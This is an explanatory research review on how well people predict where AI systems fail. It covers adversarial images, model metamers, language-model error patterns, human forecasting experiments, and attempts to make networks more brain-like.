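Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned how alien these mistakes are. They showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the label a network had chosen and a label from another image, and asked which one the machine had picked. People were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The task was harder when the alternative was the network's second choice. For a round golden blob, for example, people had to choose between "bagel" and "pretzel". They still favored the network's first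 choice for 71% of the images. In another experiment, people saw handwritten digits that a network misread because a few pixels had been altered. Most people identified the network's wrong answer more often than they would have by guessing.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between participants and images. The agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as color, and from the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

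Even if Zhou and Firestone are right, their participants had an easier task than someone relying on a network. They chose from a list of labels, and for the digits they knew that the machine had made a mistake. A user has to know beforehand that the network will fail, and when the noise is too faint to see, nothing visible in the picture indicates that it will. People may find a machine's mistake understandable afterward without having been able to predict it.

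### Inputs that only a network finds equivalent

A picture and its slightly altered adversarial version look the same to people, but a network responds to them differently. With model metamers, the network responds in the same way to images that can look different to people. *MAME*, which presents a method for finding metamers with human feedback, defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. To make one, researchers can start with a natural image, record the activity it causes at one stage of a network, and adjust a different image until it causes the same activity. If the network and people are insensitive to the same differences, people should recognize the adjusted image as the same kind of object as the natural image.

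In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created images and sounds that matched the activity natural ones produced in the late stages of vision and hearing networks. People could not recognize many of them. A network can therefore label ordinary dogs correctly and also label as a dog an image that no person would.

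Adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to a network's training set, makes the network's metamers easier for people to recognize, but it doesn't seem to make the network's decisions more brain-like in general. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, adversarially trained networks became more like one another without becoming more like the monkeys.

### Human-like mistakes in language models

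Language models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes, so they should make some of the same ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many examples. Models show anchoring, where early information influences a later judgment too much, and framing effects, where two equivalent wordings of a question get different answers. Many of the reviewed studies tested models that are now old, so the review is more useful as a list of the kinds of failure than as a guide to how common each is today.

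Song and colleagues trace these biases to three sources: the training text, the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers, and the design of the transformer. The transformer's design matters for prediction. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which makes the model sensitive to the order of information regardless of its training text. People are sensitive to order for other reasons, so people and models may respond differently in an unfamiliar case.

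In the most detailed recent comparison, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday cause and effect, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People answered only 71% of the problems correctly. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, since people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problems again.

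Irrelevant details had large effects on people's answers. When the problem was about coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but when it was about stew, fewer than 1% did. Such details also affected language models' answers. Gemma-4-12b, the model that best matched people, tended to do poorly on the same categories of problem as people did, with a correlation of 0.89, but the match within categories was only moderate.

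Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of this likeness inside the models. A transformer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Some heads respond to details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as whether a painting or a mountain is north of Ali. Others respond to the relation that should affect it, such as north or south. Switching off the first kind sharply reduced the model's agreement with people, while switching off the second kind did less damage than switching off heads at random. The human-like errors therefore depend on the parts of the model that match familiar content. Researchers can't run the same test on human brains, so it is harder to establish whether people make their errors in the same way.

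The strongest models matched people less well because they avoided common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 61% for Gemma-4-12b. Someone who expected GPT-5.2 to be misled wherever people are would underestimate it. This is some evidence against Cannell's view that language models are very human. But any model that makes few errors will match people less well, and we can't tell from this result whether the remaining errors are ones people also make.

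### Mistakes that come from predicting the next word

Other errors have no obvious human counterpart. Song and colleagues report that when a text updates a piece of information several times, the older versions interfere with recall of the newest one far more in models than in people.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces another group of errors to next-token prediction. Its main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, so a person who works letter by letter has little reason to do worse when the message is unusual. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was unlikely. It had learned to produce probable text, which made it less accurate when the right answer was improbable.

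This weakness persisted in o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, even though that training rewards right answers rather than likely ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests with o1. It did much better overall, but it was still less accurate on unlikely answers and rare tasks than on likely answers and common tasks. It also used more tokens to think about the unlikely and rare ones. Both studies are old for this field, and the effect may be smaller or absent in 2026 models.

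The 2023 paper predicted that a model would decode one sentence and fail on another of the same length. People who rely on their own sense of what is difficult would probably not expect this. The paper's predictions were based on what should be easy or hard for a system trained to predict the next word. This approach requires knowing how the system learned, but it doesn't require the system to resemble a person.

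## How well do people predict where an AI system will fail?

People can predict many failures they never experience themselves, such as a car running out of fuel. So they may be able to foresee a machine's errors even though they rarely make the same ones. Several research teams have tested this by asking people to forecast an AI system's successes, failures or choices.

### What people infer from a single answer

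Nobody can try a chatbot on every question before relying on it, so people try a few and infer from its successes and failures where else it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make this inference the human generalization function.

In one study, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, and the survey didn't name any model. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, for 18,972 judgments in all.

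Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the team trained a program to find pairs that would change them and asked about those more often. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of the two questions whether people would revise their estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81. A formula that used only whether the AI's answer was right scored 0.60. By BERT's estimates, people revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about color would probably change what people expect on a complex chemistry question, while a right answer would barely affect it.

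Judging what someone can do from how they did on a related task is sensible with people, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus. It works less well on language models. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions three soccer players held after a series of swaps. People who saw that answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

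### How a better model can do worse

Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, and A will get all of it right. The same user may see B solve a multivariable calculus problem and conclude that it can do any mathematics. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, B will then get a third of its work wrong.

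Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of question *x* among the questions people give to model *f*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Improving a model raises *t* on some questions, but it can also shift *h* toward questions that the model still gets wrong.

To see whether this matters for real models, the researchers compared eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Let *b* be the probability people assign to a model answering a question correctly. The question adds *b* to the score if the model is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, where α is the weight on mistakes. A user with α = 1 should give the model any question it has at least a 50% chance of answering correctly, while a user with α = 99 should require at least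 a 99% chance. The final score is a fraction of the highest score possible for that model.

With α = 1, GPT-4 did best, at 0.57, and Alpaca did worst, at 0.47. With α = 99, which puts nearly all the weight on questions the model got wrong, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392. A score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. GPT-4 probably came last because it more often gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations of it, including on questions it will fail.

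This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic example suggests. The best and worst models differ by only 0.013 at α = 99, and the beliefs come from BERT, not from people deciding what to delegate. Each model is also scored against its own maximum, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. The result suggests that people's confidence is slightly more misplaced on GPT-4's failures, but it does not suggest that they would be better off using Alpaca.

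### Forecasts about AI and forecasts about people

People's poor predictions of an AI system are more informative if the same people would predict a person better. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) makes this comparison for economic decisions. In the study, 300 Americans made nine decisions for small sums of money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when deciding on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true average. Later, 300 other people made the same decisions and predicted what the rest of their group would choose.

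| Decision | GPT-4o, predicted | GPT-4o, actual | People, predicted | People, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 36 | 12 | 33 | 31 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 32 | 49 | 24 | 20 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 51% | 10% | 56% | 55% |
| Number picked when aiming for two-thirds of the average pick (0 to 100) | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

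*Average predictions and choices in four of the decisions.*

In all nine decisions, the average prediction for GPT-4o was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. People who gave away more tokens also expected GPT-4o to give away more. The second group projected their own preferences to a similar degree when predicting other people. People seem to have used themselves as a model in both cases, and this probably worked for predicting other people because the average person is similar to them. This is what we would expect from the argument from familiarity.

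The comparison has limits. GPT-4o had to state its choice without reasoning first, and participants didn't know which model they were predicting. The two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age. The second group also predicted only averages, which is easier than predicting individual choices.

In *Human control redressed* (2023), Kandul, Micheli and colleagues tested how well people predict success and failure in a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The 119 participants, mostly students, first played 30 rounds. They then watched recorded landing attempts by a person and by a small neural network trained with reinforcement learning. Each recording stopped half to three-quarters of the way through, and participants guessed whether the landing would succeed. The researchers set up the game so that the network and the person did equally well.

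| Landing | Correct guesses, network | Correct guesses, person |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 62% | 70% |
| Failed | 54% | 66% |

*Results when participants knew who was flying. Random guessing would give 50%.*

The gap was similar when participants didn't know who was flying, so their opinions about AI didn't cause it. It probably came from differences in how people and the network flew. People usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then descended. The network tended to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground to the pad, which looks to a human player like a landing going wrong. Participants guessed that they had predicted both about equally well, although they were worse at predicting the network.

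Both experiments agree with the earlier study of economic games in which people predicted human players better than artificial ones. But the students had spent 30 rounds practicing flying the way humans do, and had no comparable practice with the network's method. They also got no feedback on their guesses. With an hour of feedback, they might have found the sideways slide as easy to interpret as a normal descent.

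### Difficulty for people is an unreliable guide

People expect a question that is hard for them to be hard for an AI system too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether this expectation is correct, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did worse than people on the problems people found easy. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

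The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on such problems and 222 people to predict a randomly chosen person's. As problems got harder for humans, expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as expectations of a person. The participants therefore seem to have known that ChatGPT was different, but they didn't adjust their expectations enough. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, although the two failures were equally informative for this model.

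How difficult people find a task can help predict whether an AI system will fail at it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that, across several families of language models, questions that are easier for people tend to be easier for the models. But even on the easiest questions, the larger models that developers had fine-tuned with human feedback made some errors, and people checking the answers didn't reliably catch them. Earlier models had often avoided hard questions, while the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. *SciPredict* (2026), which had models forecast the results of scientific experiments, also found that they were more accurate on experiments that human experts judged easier to predict. The models' own confidence ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

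These results are compatible, because they concern different tasks and an average trend can have many exceptions. Suppose a model gets 97% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones. Someone who uses difficulty as a guide will correctly give it the easy ones but won't know which 3% of its answers are wrong, and checking them all may take as long as answering the questions without the model.

People also tend to assume that abilities go together. A person who is good at physics is usually good at algebra, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated in the same way, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

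Such habits can also make people too pessimistic. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot that usually gives useful answers, had failed. Some failures were understandable, as when a parent asks which car seat to buy and gets advice on where to install one. Others were equally useless but stranger, as advice about baby food would have been. Of those who saw the understandable failures, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

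Strange errors don't always make people less willing to use an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error in ten diagrams bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Bids differed by only about a cent between people who saw errors on easy diagrams and those who saw them on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because the pattern of errors was simple enough for people to see.

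Much less is known about how well people predict newer models. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but they chose the examples, so these can't show how common the problems are, and those models are now old too. Direct tests of people's forecasts have mostly used GPT-4o or earlier models. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like those in the school test, so people who predict a correct answer will be right more often. The remaining failures may be harder to foresee, because people have fewer examples to learn from.

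### Fluent answers and missing feedback

People often judge whether an answer is right by how well it is written. This works to some extent with human experts, who tend to hesitate or become vague at the limits of what they know. But a language model can write just as fluently when it doesn't have the facts.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability that people gave to the answer being right after reading the model's explanation. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were, and they were worse than the models' internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the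 model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. So some of the apparent unpredictability arises because users don't get information that the system has.

Careful readers can also miss a chatbot's errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks got denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, such as a clear structure and plausible citations, and accepted some well-written wrong answers as credible.

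People can't learn from failures they don't notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. It labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes ChatGPT stated something false with complete confidence and the user accepted it, and sometimes it answered a slightly different question from the one the user had meant to ask. Open complaints and corrections were relatively most common in software development, where running the code often reveals a mistake quickly.

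A user may notice a failure without complaining about it. Most of the conversations consisted of a single request, and a user who recognized a bad answer may have just closed the window. In conversations with more than one request, users gave no sign of noticing 50% of the failures. The 79% is therefore better read as the share of failures a company would miss if it relied on complaints than as the share that users did not notice.

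Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the original requests. The failure rate fell from 42% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, though most of the failures were still labeled invisible. But the original users never saw the new answers, so this part of the study can't show whether people notice the failures of newer models.

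### Can people learn a system's weak spots?

Experience with feedback helps, but less than one might hope. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy and labeled blue, and half were hard and labeled green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

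When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on the best policy and 34% gave every problem to the AI. When the researchers presented the same system as a nameless black box, 73% settled on the best policy and 15% gave every problem to the AI. The system's mechanism and success rates were the same in both versions, so some of the error came from people treating the AI as they would a person, who would be unlikely to be good at hard problems but mediocre at easy ones. The mistake made little difference here, since giving the AI ten problems of each type would yield about 13 successes, compared with 14 for the best policy.

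Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried teaching people where a model fails. They used a program to group the model's errors and describe each group in words, then taught users the descriptions. When users worked with GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge, the teaching did not make them more accurate.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a user may know that the model will get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it herself. They repeated the experiment with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, but asked only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the model's errors. The gain was larger for those without graduate training in computer science.

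The effect was large, but participants saw the same questions before and after the teaching, and no untaught group saw them twice for comparison. Teaching also made predictions worse on some topics. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. Each topic had very few questions, so the declines matter more than the exact figures.

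Stringham and colleagues also looked at which failures are worth teaching people about. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and counted a skill as a weak spot if a model got at least a third of the problems requiring it wrong. GPT-3.5 had five weak spots, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. If this is typical, teaching people about weak spots will help less as models improve, because more of the remaining errors will be scattered across skills where the model is usually right.

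In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied the error boundary, which separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. Participants received an AI system's advice on tasks such as spotting defective products and had to decide when to overrule it. They did better when the boundary was simple, meaning few features were needed to describe it, and when it was consistent, meaning the system always failed on the same kind of case. For example, users can easily learn that a camera misreads license plates at night. They will have more trouble if it misreads only plates with a letter in third place on wet nights, and more still if it misreads those plates only half the time.

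By this standard, a slightly less accurate system with a simple error boundary can be the better choice, because its users will know when to step in. This is harder to know with language models, because their errors can depend on details that people don't consider relevant and can vary from run to run.

### Do explanations help?

There is mixed evidence at best that explaining how an AI system works, or why it gave an answer, helps people predict where it will fail. *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2018) tested this with a model that answered questions about pictures. People tried to predict the model's answers and failures, and some of them were given explanations, such as a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer. The explanations didn't improve people's predictions, but seeing the model's actual answer after each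 guess did.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining how an AI system works can make people less careful when using it. In the study, 48 people watched one of two videos and then wrote a job application letter with an AI writing assistant. Both videos showed how to use the assistant, and one also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. People who had watched the video with the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors.

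One possible reason is that understanding the assistant made people trust it more than they should have. But only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. Although that difference was not statistically significant, it could easily affect how many grammatical errors people let through. Also, an explanation can only help people predict failures if it covers their cause, and knowing how a language model picks its next words does little to help people predict that a particular suggestion will contain a spelling mistake, especially one that an experimenter inserted.

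### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a more hopeful example of people learning from an unfamiliar mechanism. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. It plays far better than any person, and some of its moves puzzle experts.

Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for ideas in AlphaZero's internal activity that human players could learn. They searched for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. For each one, they collected chess positions in which the idea mattered. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions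 than on the first ones.

This shows that people can learn some of the ideas a system uses to play a game, even when those ideas differ from their own. But the conditions were very favorable, because the students were among the best players in the world, the rules of chess never change, and researchers had selected the ideas for being teachable. The grandmasters also learned what AlphaZero would do well, not where it would go wrong. A person supervising a coding agent needs to predict where it will go wrong, and usually has neither a grandmaster's expertise nor carefully chosen examples.

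### Unfamiliar mechanisms, little experience and frequent updates

People might predict AI systems badly because the systems work in unfamiliar ways, because people have had little practice with them, or because developers keep changing them. Only the first reason relates to departing from biology, and most experiments don't separate it from the other two.

Calculators show that an unfamiliar mechanism is not enough to make a machine unpredictable. As Anthis and colleagues point out, a calculator can't hold a conversation and is far better than people at arithmetic, yet everyone knows what to expect from it. They distinguish between how well a system's abilities match people's prior expectations and how clearly people understand those abilities. When the abilities match expectations, people can understand them clearly after a few observations. When they don't, people can still learn them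 through long experience, or quickly if the pattern is easy to notice. On this account, an unfamiliar mechanism slows learning without preventing it.

The effect of experience is harder to judge. In He and colleagues' study, people who used AI more often were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices. But ordinary use of a chatbot rarely shows anyone how it gambles or shares money with strangers, so this result may not mean that experience doesn't help. The 60 rounds of mathematics problems are better evidence, because people got feedback on the task they had to predict. More than a quarter of the participants still missed the best policy, even with the black-box version and two color-coded types of problem. Real work involves many more types of problem, which aren't color-coded.

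Updates can make what people have learned about a system's failures out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a second 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, showed that a more accurate new version can make a person and an AI system perform worse together. Suppose a doctor has learned that a diagnostic program is reliable for patients under 50 and checks its results only for older ones. If an update halves the program's errors overall but introduces a few among younger patients, the doctor will miss the new errors. Language models may change in similar ways, as successive versions of Claude Opus did on silhouettes. A system built exactly like a brain would have the same problem if its owner retrained it every few months.

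A better-controlled experiment would give people the same amount of feedback on a person and on an AI system that isn't updated and whose errors are as frequent and regular as the person's, then test their predictions on new kinds of task. If people predicted both equally well, lack of practice would explain most of the gap seen in studies so far. If they still did worse with the AI system, its unfamiliar mechanism would be the better explanation. The study of economic games came closest to this design because it matched players, but it didn't use language models.

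Current evidence best supports the view that people's first guesses about where an AI system will fail are worse when its mechanisms are unfamiliar. Whether the guesses improve depends on how simple the system's error pattern is, how long it stays the same, and whether people find out when they guessed wrong. Developers can partly control all three without making the system more like a brain.

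## Does making a model more brain-like change how it behaves?

People and AI systems differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much any single difference matters. A better test is to make one part of a network more brain-like, keep the rest the same, and see how its behavior changes. Researchers have done this by building in copies of brain circuits and by training networks on brain recordings or people's judgments.

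### A simulated visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 existing image classifiers. The better a network predicted the activity of neurons in monkey V1, the better it withstood adversarial images, with a correlation of 0.85. To test whether this similarity to V1 caused the robustness, they built a model of V1 and replaced a network's first few layers with it.

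The model works in three steps. First, a bank of filters responds to stripes of various widths and orientations, in proportions that match measurements of monkey neurons. Half the units then act like simple cells, which respond to a stripe only in an exact position, and half act like complex cells, which still respond if the stripe shifts slightly. Finally, the program adds random noise to each unit, with more noise for more active units, because real neurons also respond a little differently each time. These steps stay fixed while the rest of the network learns by backpropagation as usual.

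| Version of ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | Common corruptions | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 39% | 16% |
| With simulated V1 | 72% | 40% | 51% |
| With adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 52% |

*Accuracy. The corruptions include blur, noise and bad weather.*

The simulated V1 tripled ResNet-50's accuracy on adversarial images but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by four percentage points. It made little difference to accuracy on images with common corruptions. It also made two other networks much more robust to adversarial images.

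Much of the gain depended on the noise. Removing it lowered accuracy on adversarial images by 31 points, but the model predicted V1 activity about equally well with or without it. The brain-likeness score therefore did not reflect the feature that most affected behavior. The filters also contributed, since adding the same noise to a standard ResNet-50 gave less than half of the improvement.

It is less clear how closely the filters must match a monkey's. When Dapello and colleagues sampled the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, robustness hardly changed. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated this comparison on smaller images and found that sampling evenly made networks 8.7% less robust to corruptions.

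A more robust network isn't always easier to predict. Someone who knows that the images are adversarial can forecast that the standard ResNet-50 will fail on every one and be right 84% of the time. The version with a simulated V1 succeeds about half the time, so making the same forecast for every image is no better than a coin toss. The best Brier score possible without further information therefore rises from 0.14 to 0.25 (lower is better). But someone who doesn't know about the attack will expect the network's usual accuracy, and the simulated V1 makes that person's forecasts better, lowering their Brier score from about 0.49 to 0.29.

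### More biological learning rules

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) kept the network's design fixed and changed how it learned. The study compared backpropagation with three rules that are closer to biology: spike-timing-dependent plasticity; feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections; and predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from its prediction errors. Small networks used these rules to learn to sort 8,000 tiny pictures into ten categories. Leutenegger then measured how similar the networks' representations were to V1 activity in three people who had looked at 720 photographs.

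Every learning rule seemed to make the networks less similar to V1 than they were before training. After one pass through the pictures, backpropagation had removed 90% of the similarity and predictive coding only 25%, which suggested that more biologically realistic learning rules keep a network more similar to the brain.

In August, Leutenegger withdrew that conclusion. A software error had rescaled two networks' activity for each batch of pictures, which hid how much the networks had changed. With the error fixed, predictive coding reduced the similarity to V1 more than backpropagation did. In a further correction, Leutenegger withdrew the claim that training reduces the similarity under every rule, because the result depends on how the data are processed. When Leutenegger put all the units within each network on the same scale, the network trained by backpropagation matched V1 slightly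 better than an untrained one.

Leutenegger's November follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), also fitted formulas that predict V1 activity from a network's activity. The trained network did better than the untrained one in two separate sets of brain recordings. But a formula using only the brightness and contrast of different parts of each picture did better than any of the networks. Comparisons like these can hardly settle which learning rule is the most brain-like.

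They also measure resemblance to the brain, not behavior, so they can't show whether a more biological rule changes which mistakes a network makes. The more biological rules don't yet work well on large sets of images, so nobody can test this on networks as capable as the ones people use.

### Training on brain recordings

Another approach is to keep the usual design and learning rule but train the network to match recorded brain activity. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) did this with recordings from the V1 of mice. The training minimized

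total loss = labeling loss + α × similarity loss.

The labeling loss is high when the network mislabels pictures. The similarity loss is high when two pictures cause similar activity in mouse V1 but not in the network, or the reverse. The number α sets how much the similarity loss counts. Networks trained this way withstood noise and adversarial images better than networks trained only on labels, though adversarial training still worked much better.

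This gain may have had little to do with brains. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, noticed that the V1 similarities used in the 2019 study had a correlation of 0.83 with the similarity between the pictures' pixels. They therefore replaced the mouse data with a rule. The network had to represent two pictures as alike if their pixel similarity was above a threshold, usually 0.8, as opposites if it was below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise.

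Networks trained with this rule withstood random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack about as well as those trained on mouse data. Both failed against a third kind. The rule made networks rely more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail, and training on mouse data may mostly have had the same effect. In the experiment by Wolff and colleagues, blurring the test images, which also removes fine detail, was enough to make CLIP's errors more human-like.

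Pixels are less likely to explain results from later stages of vision, where neurons respond to more complex features. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained networks to match recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, one of these later stages. They conclude that the closer match made the networks more robust and their behavior more human-like, and that more recordings would probably add to the gains. This is the most direct evidence that making a network's representations more brain-like also makes its behavior more human-like.

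The effect may not generalize well. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) note in *BIRD* that the gains from training on neural data shrink on kinds of pictures that the neural recordings didn't cover.

*BIRD* also shows that a network can learn robustness from another network's representations instead of a brain's. The teacher was a small network that had learned to handle 15 kinds of corruption. The student was trained only on clean pictures, but it was rewarded for representing them in a similar way to the teacher, as measured by CKA. When the student had to sort pictures into 100 categories and the teacher had learned only ten, the student's accuracy on a mix of clean and corrupted pictures rose by 4.5 points on average. That closed about a third of the gap to a student trained directly on corrupted pictures.

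Across more than 400 teacher-student pairs, three measurable properties of the teacher's representations, including how useful they were for the student's task, explained up to 85% of the variation in how well the transfer worked. Pogoncheff and Beyeler could therefore largely predict the effect of this training from measurements, without considering whether either network resembled a brain.

### What brain data is worth

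*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when brain recordings should help. In the model, both the brain's activity and the right answers are weighted sums of features of the input, plus noise. The value *v* of a set of recordings is the number of extra labeled examples that would reduce a network's error by the same amount.

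This value has a ceiling. With unlimited recordings and a very large number of labeled examples, it approaches

*v* = σ²(*d* − *k*)² / (*d* × *m*²),

where *d* is the number of input features, *k* is the number of dimensions of the input that the recorded activity tracks, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and *m* is the size of the part of the task that the recorded activity doesn't track. If *d* is 100, *k* is 10, σ² is 1 and *m* is 0.1, the recordings are worth 8,100 labeled examples. If *m* doubles, they are worth only a quarter as much.

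Such recordings would help a developer with 8,100 labeled examples about as much as doubling the data, but they would save a developer with a million examples less than 1% of them. This suggests that brain data will add little for tasks with plenty of examples, though it could still help where examples are scarce.

In the model, brain data helps by indicating which input features to ignore. That can make a network more robust when those features change, but for some adversarial inputs, training on brain data makes the network worse than training on labels alone. The model also implies that even recordings unrelated to the task can help slightly, because the extra constraint keeps a network from fitting noise in its labels. An improvement after training on brain data is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything specific to brains, unless the researchers also tried a substitute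 for that data, as Attias and colleagues did. Real brains and networks are far from linear, so the formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating exact values.

### Moving language models toward the brain and away from it

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to be less brain-like. They used fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. They trained an added component to predict the readers' brain activity from the model's activity. At the same time, they trained the model to make this prediction fail while staying good at predicting the words of the stories.

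The comparison model went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, so any harm from the procedure itself should have affected both models. Merlin and Toneva also trained a third, brain-tuned model to predict brain activity better.

They tested the models on more than 200 sets of language tasks, covering areas such as grammar, meaning and reasoning. The brain-misaligned models did worse overall than the comparison models, and the difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of recordings. With the other set, where the procedure had removed less of the match with the brain, the results were inconsistent. The brain-tuned models beat the comparison models in every setting but didn't always beat the original models, so part of their lead may reflect damage that the shuffled training did to the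 comparison models.

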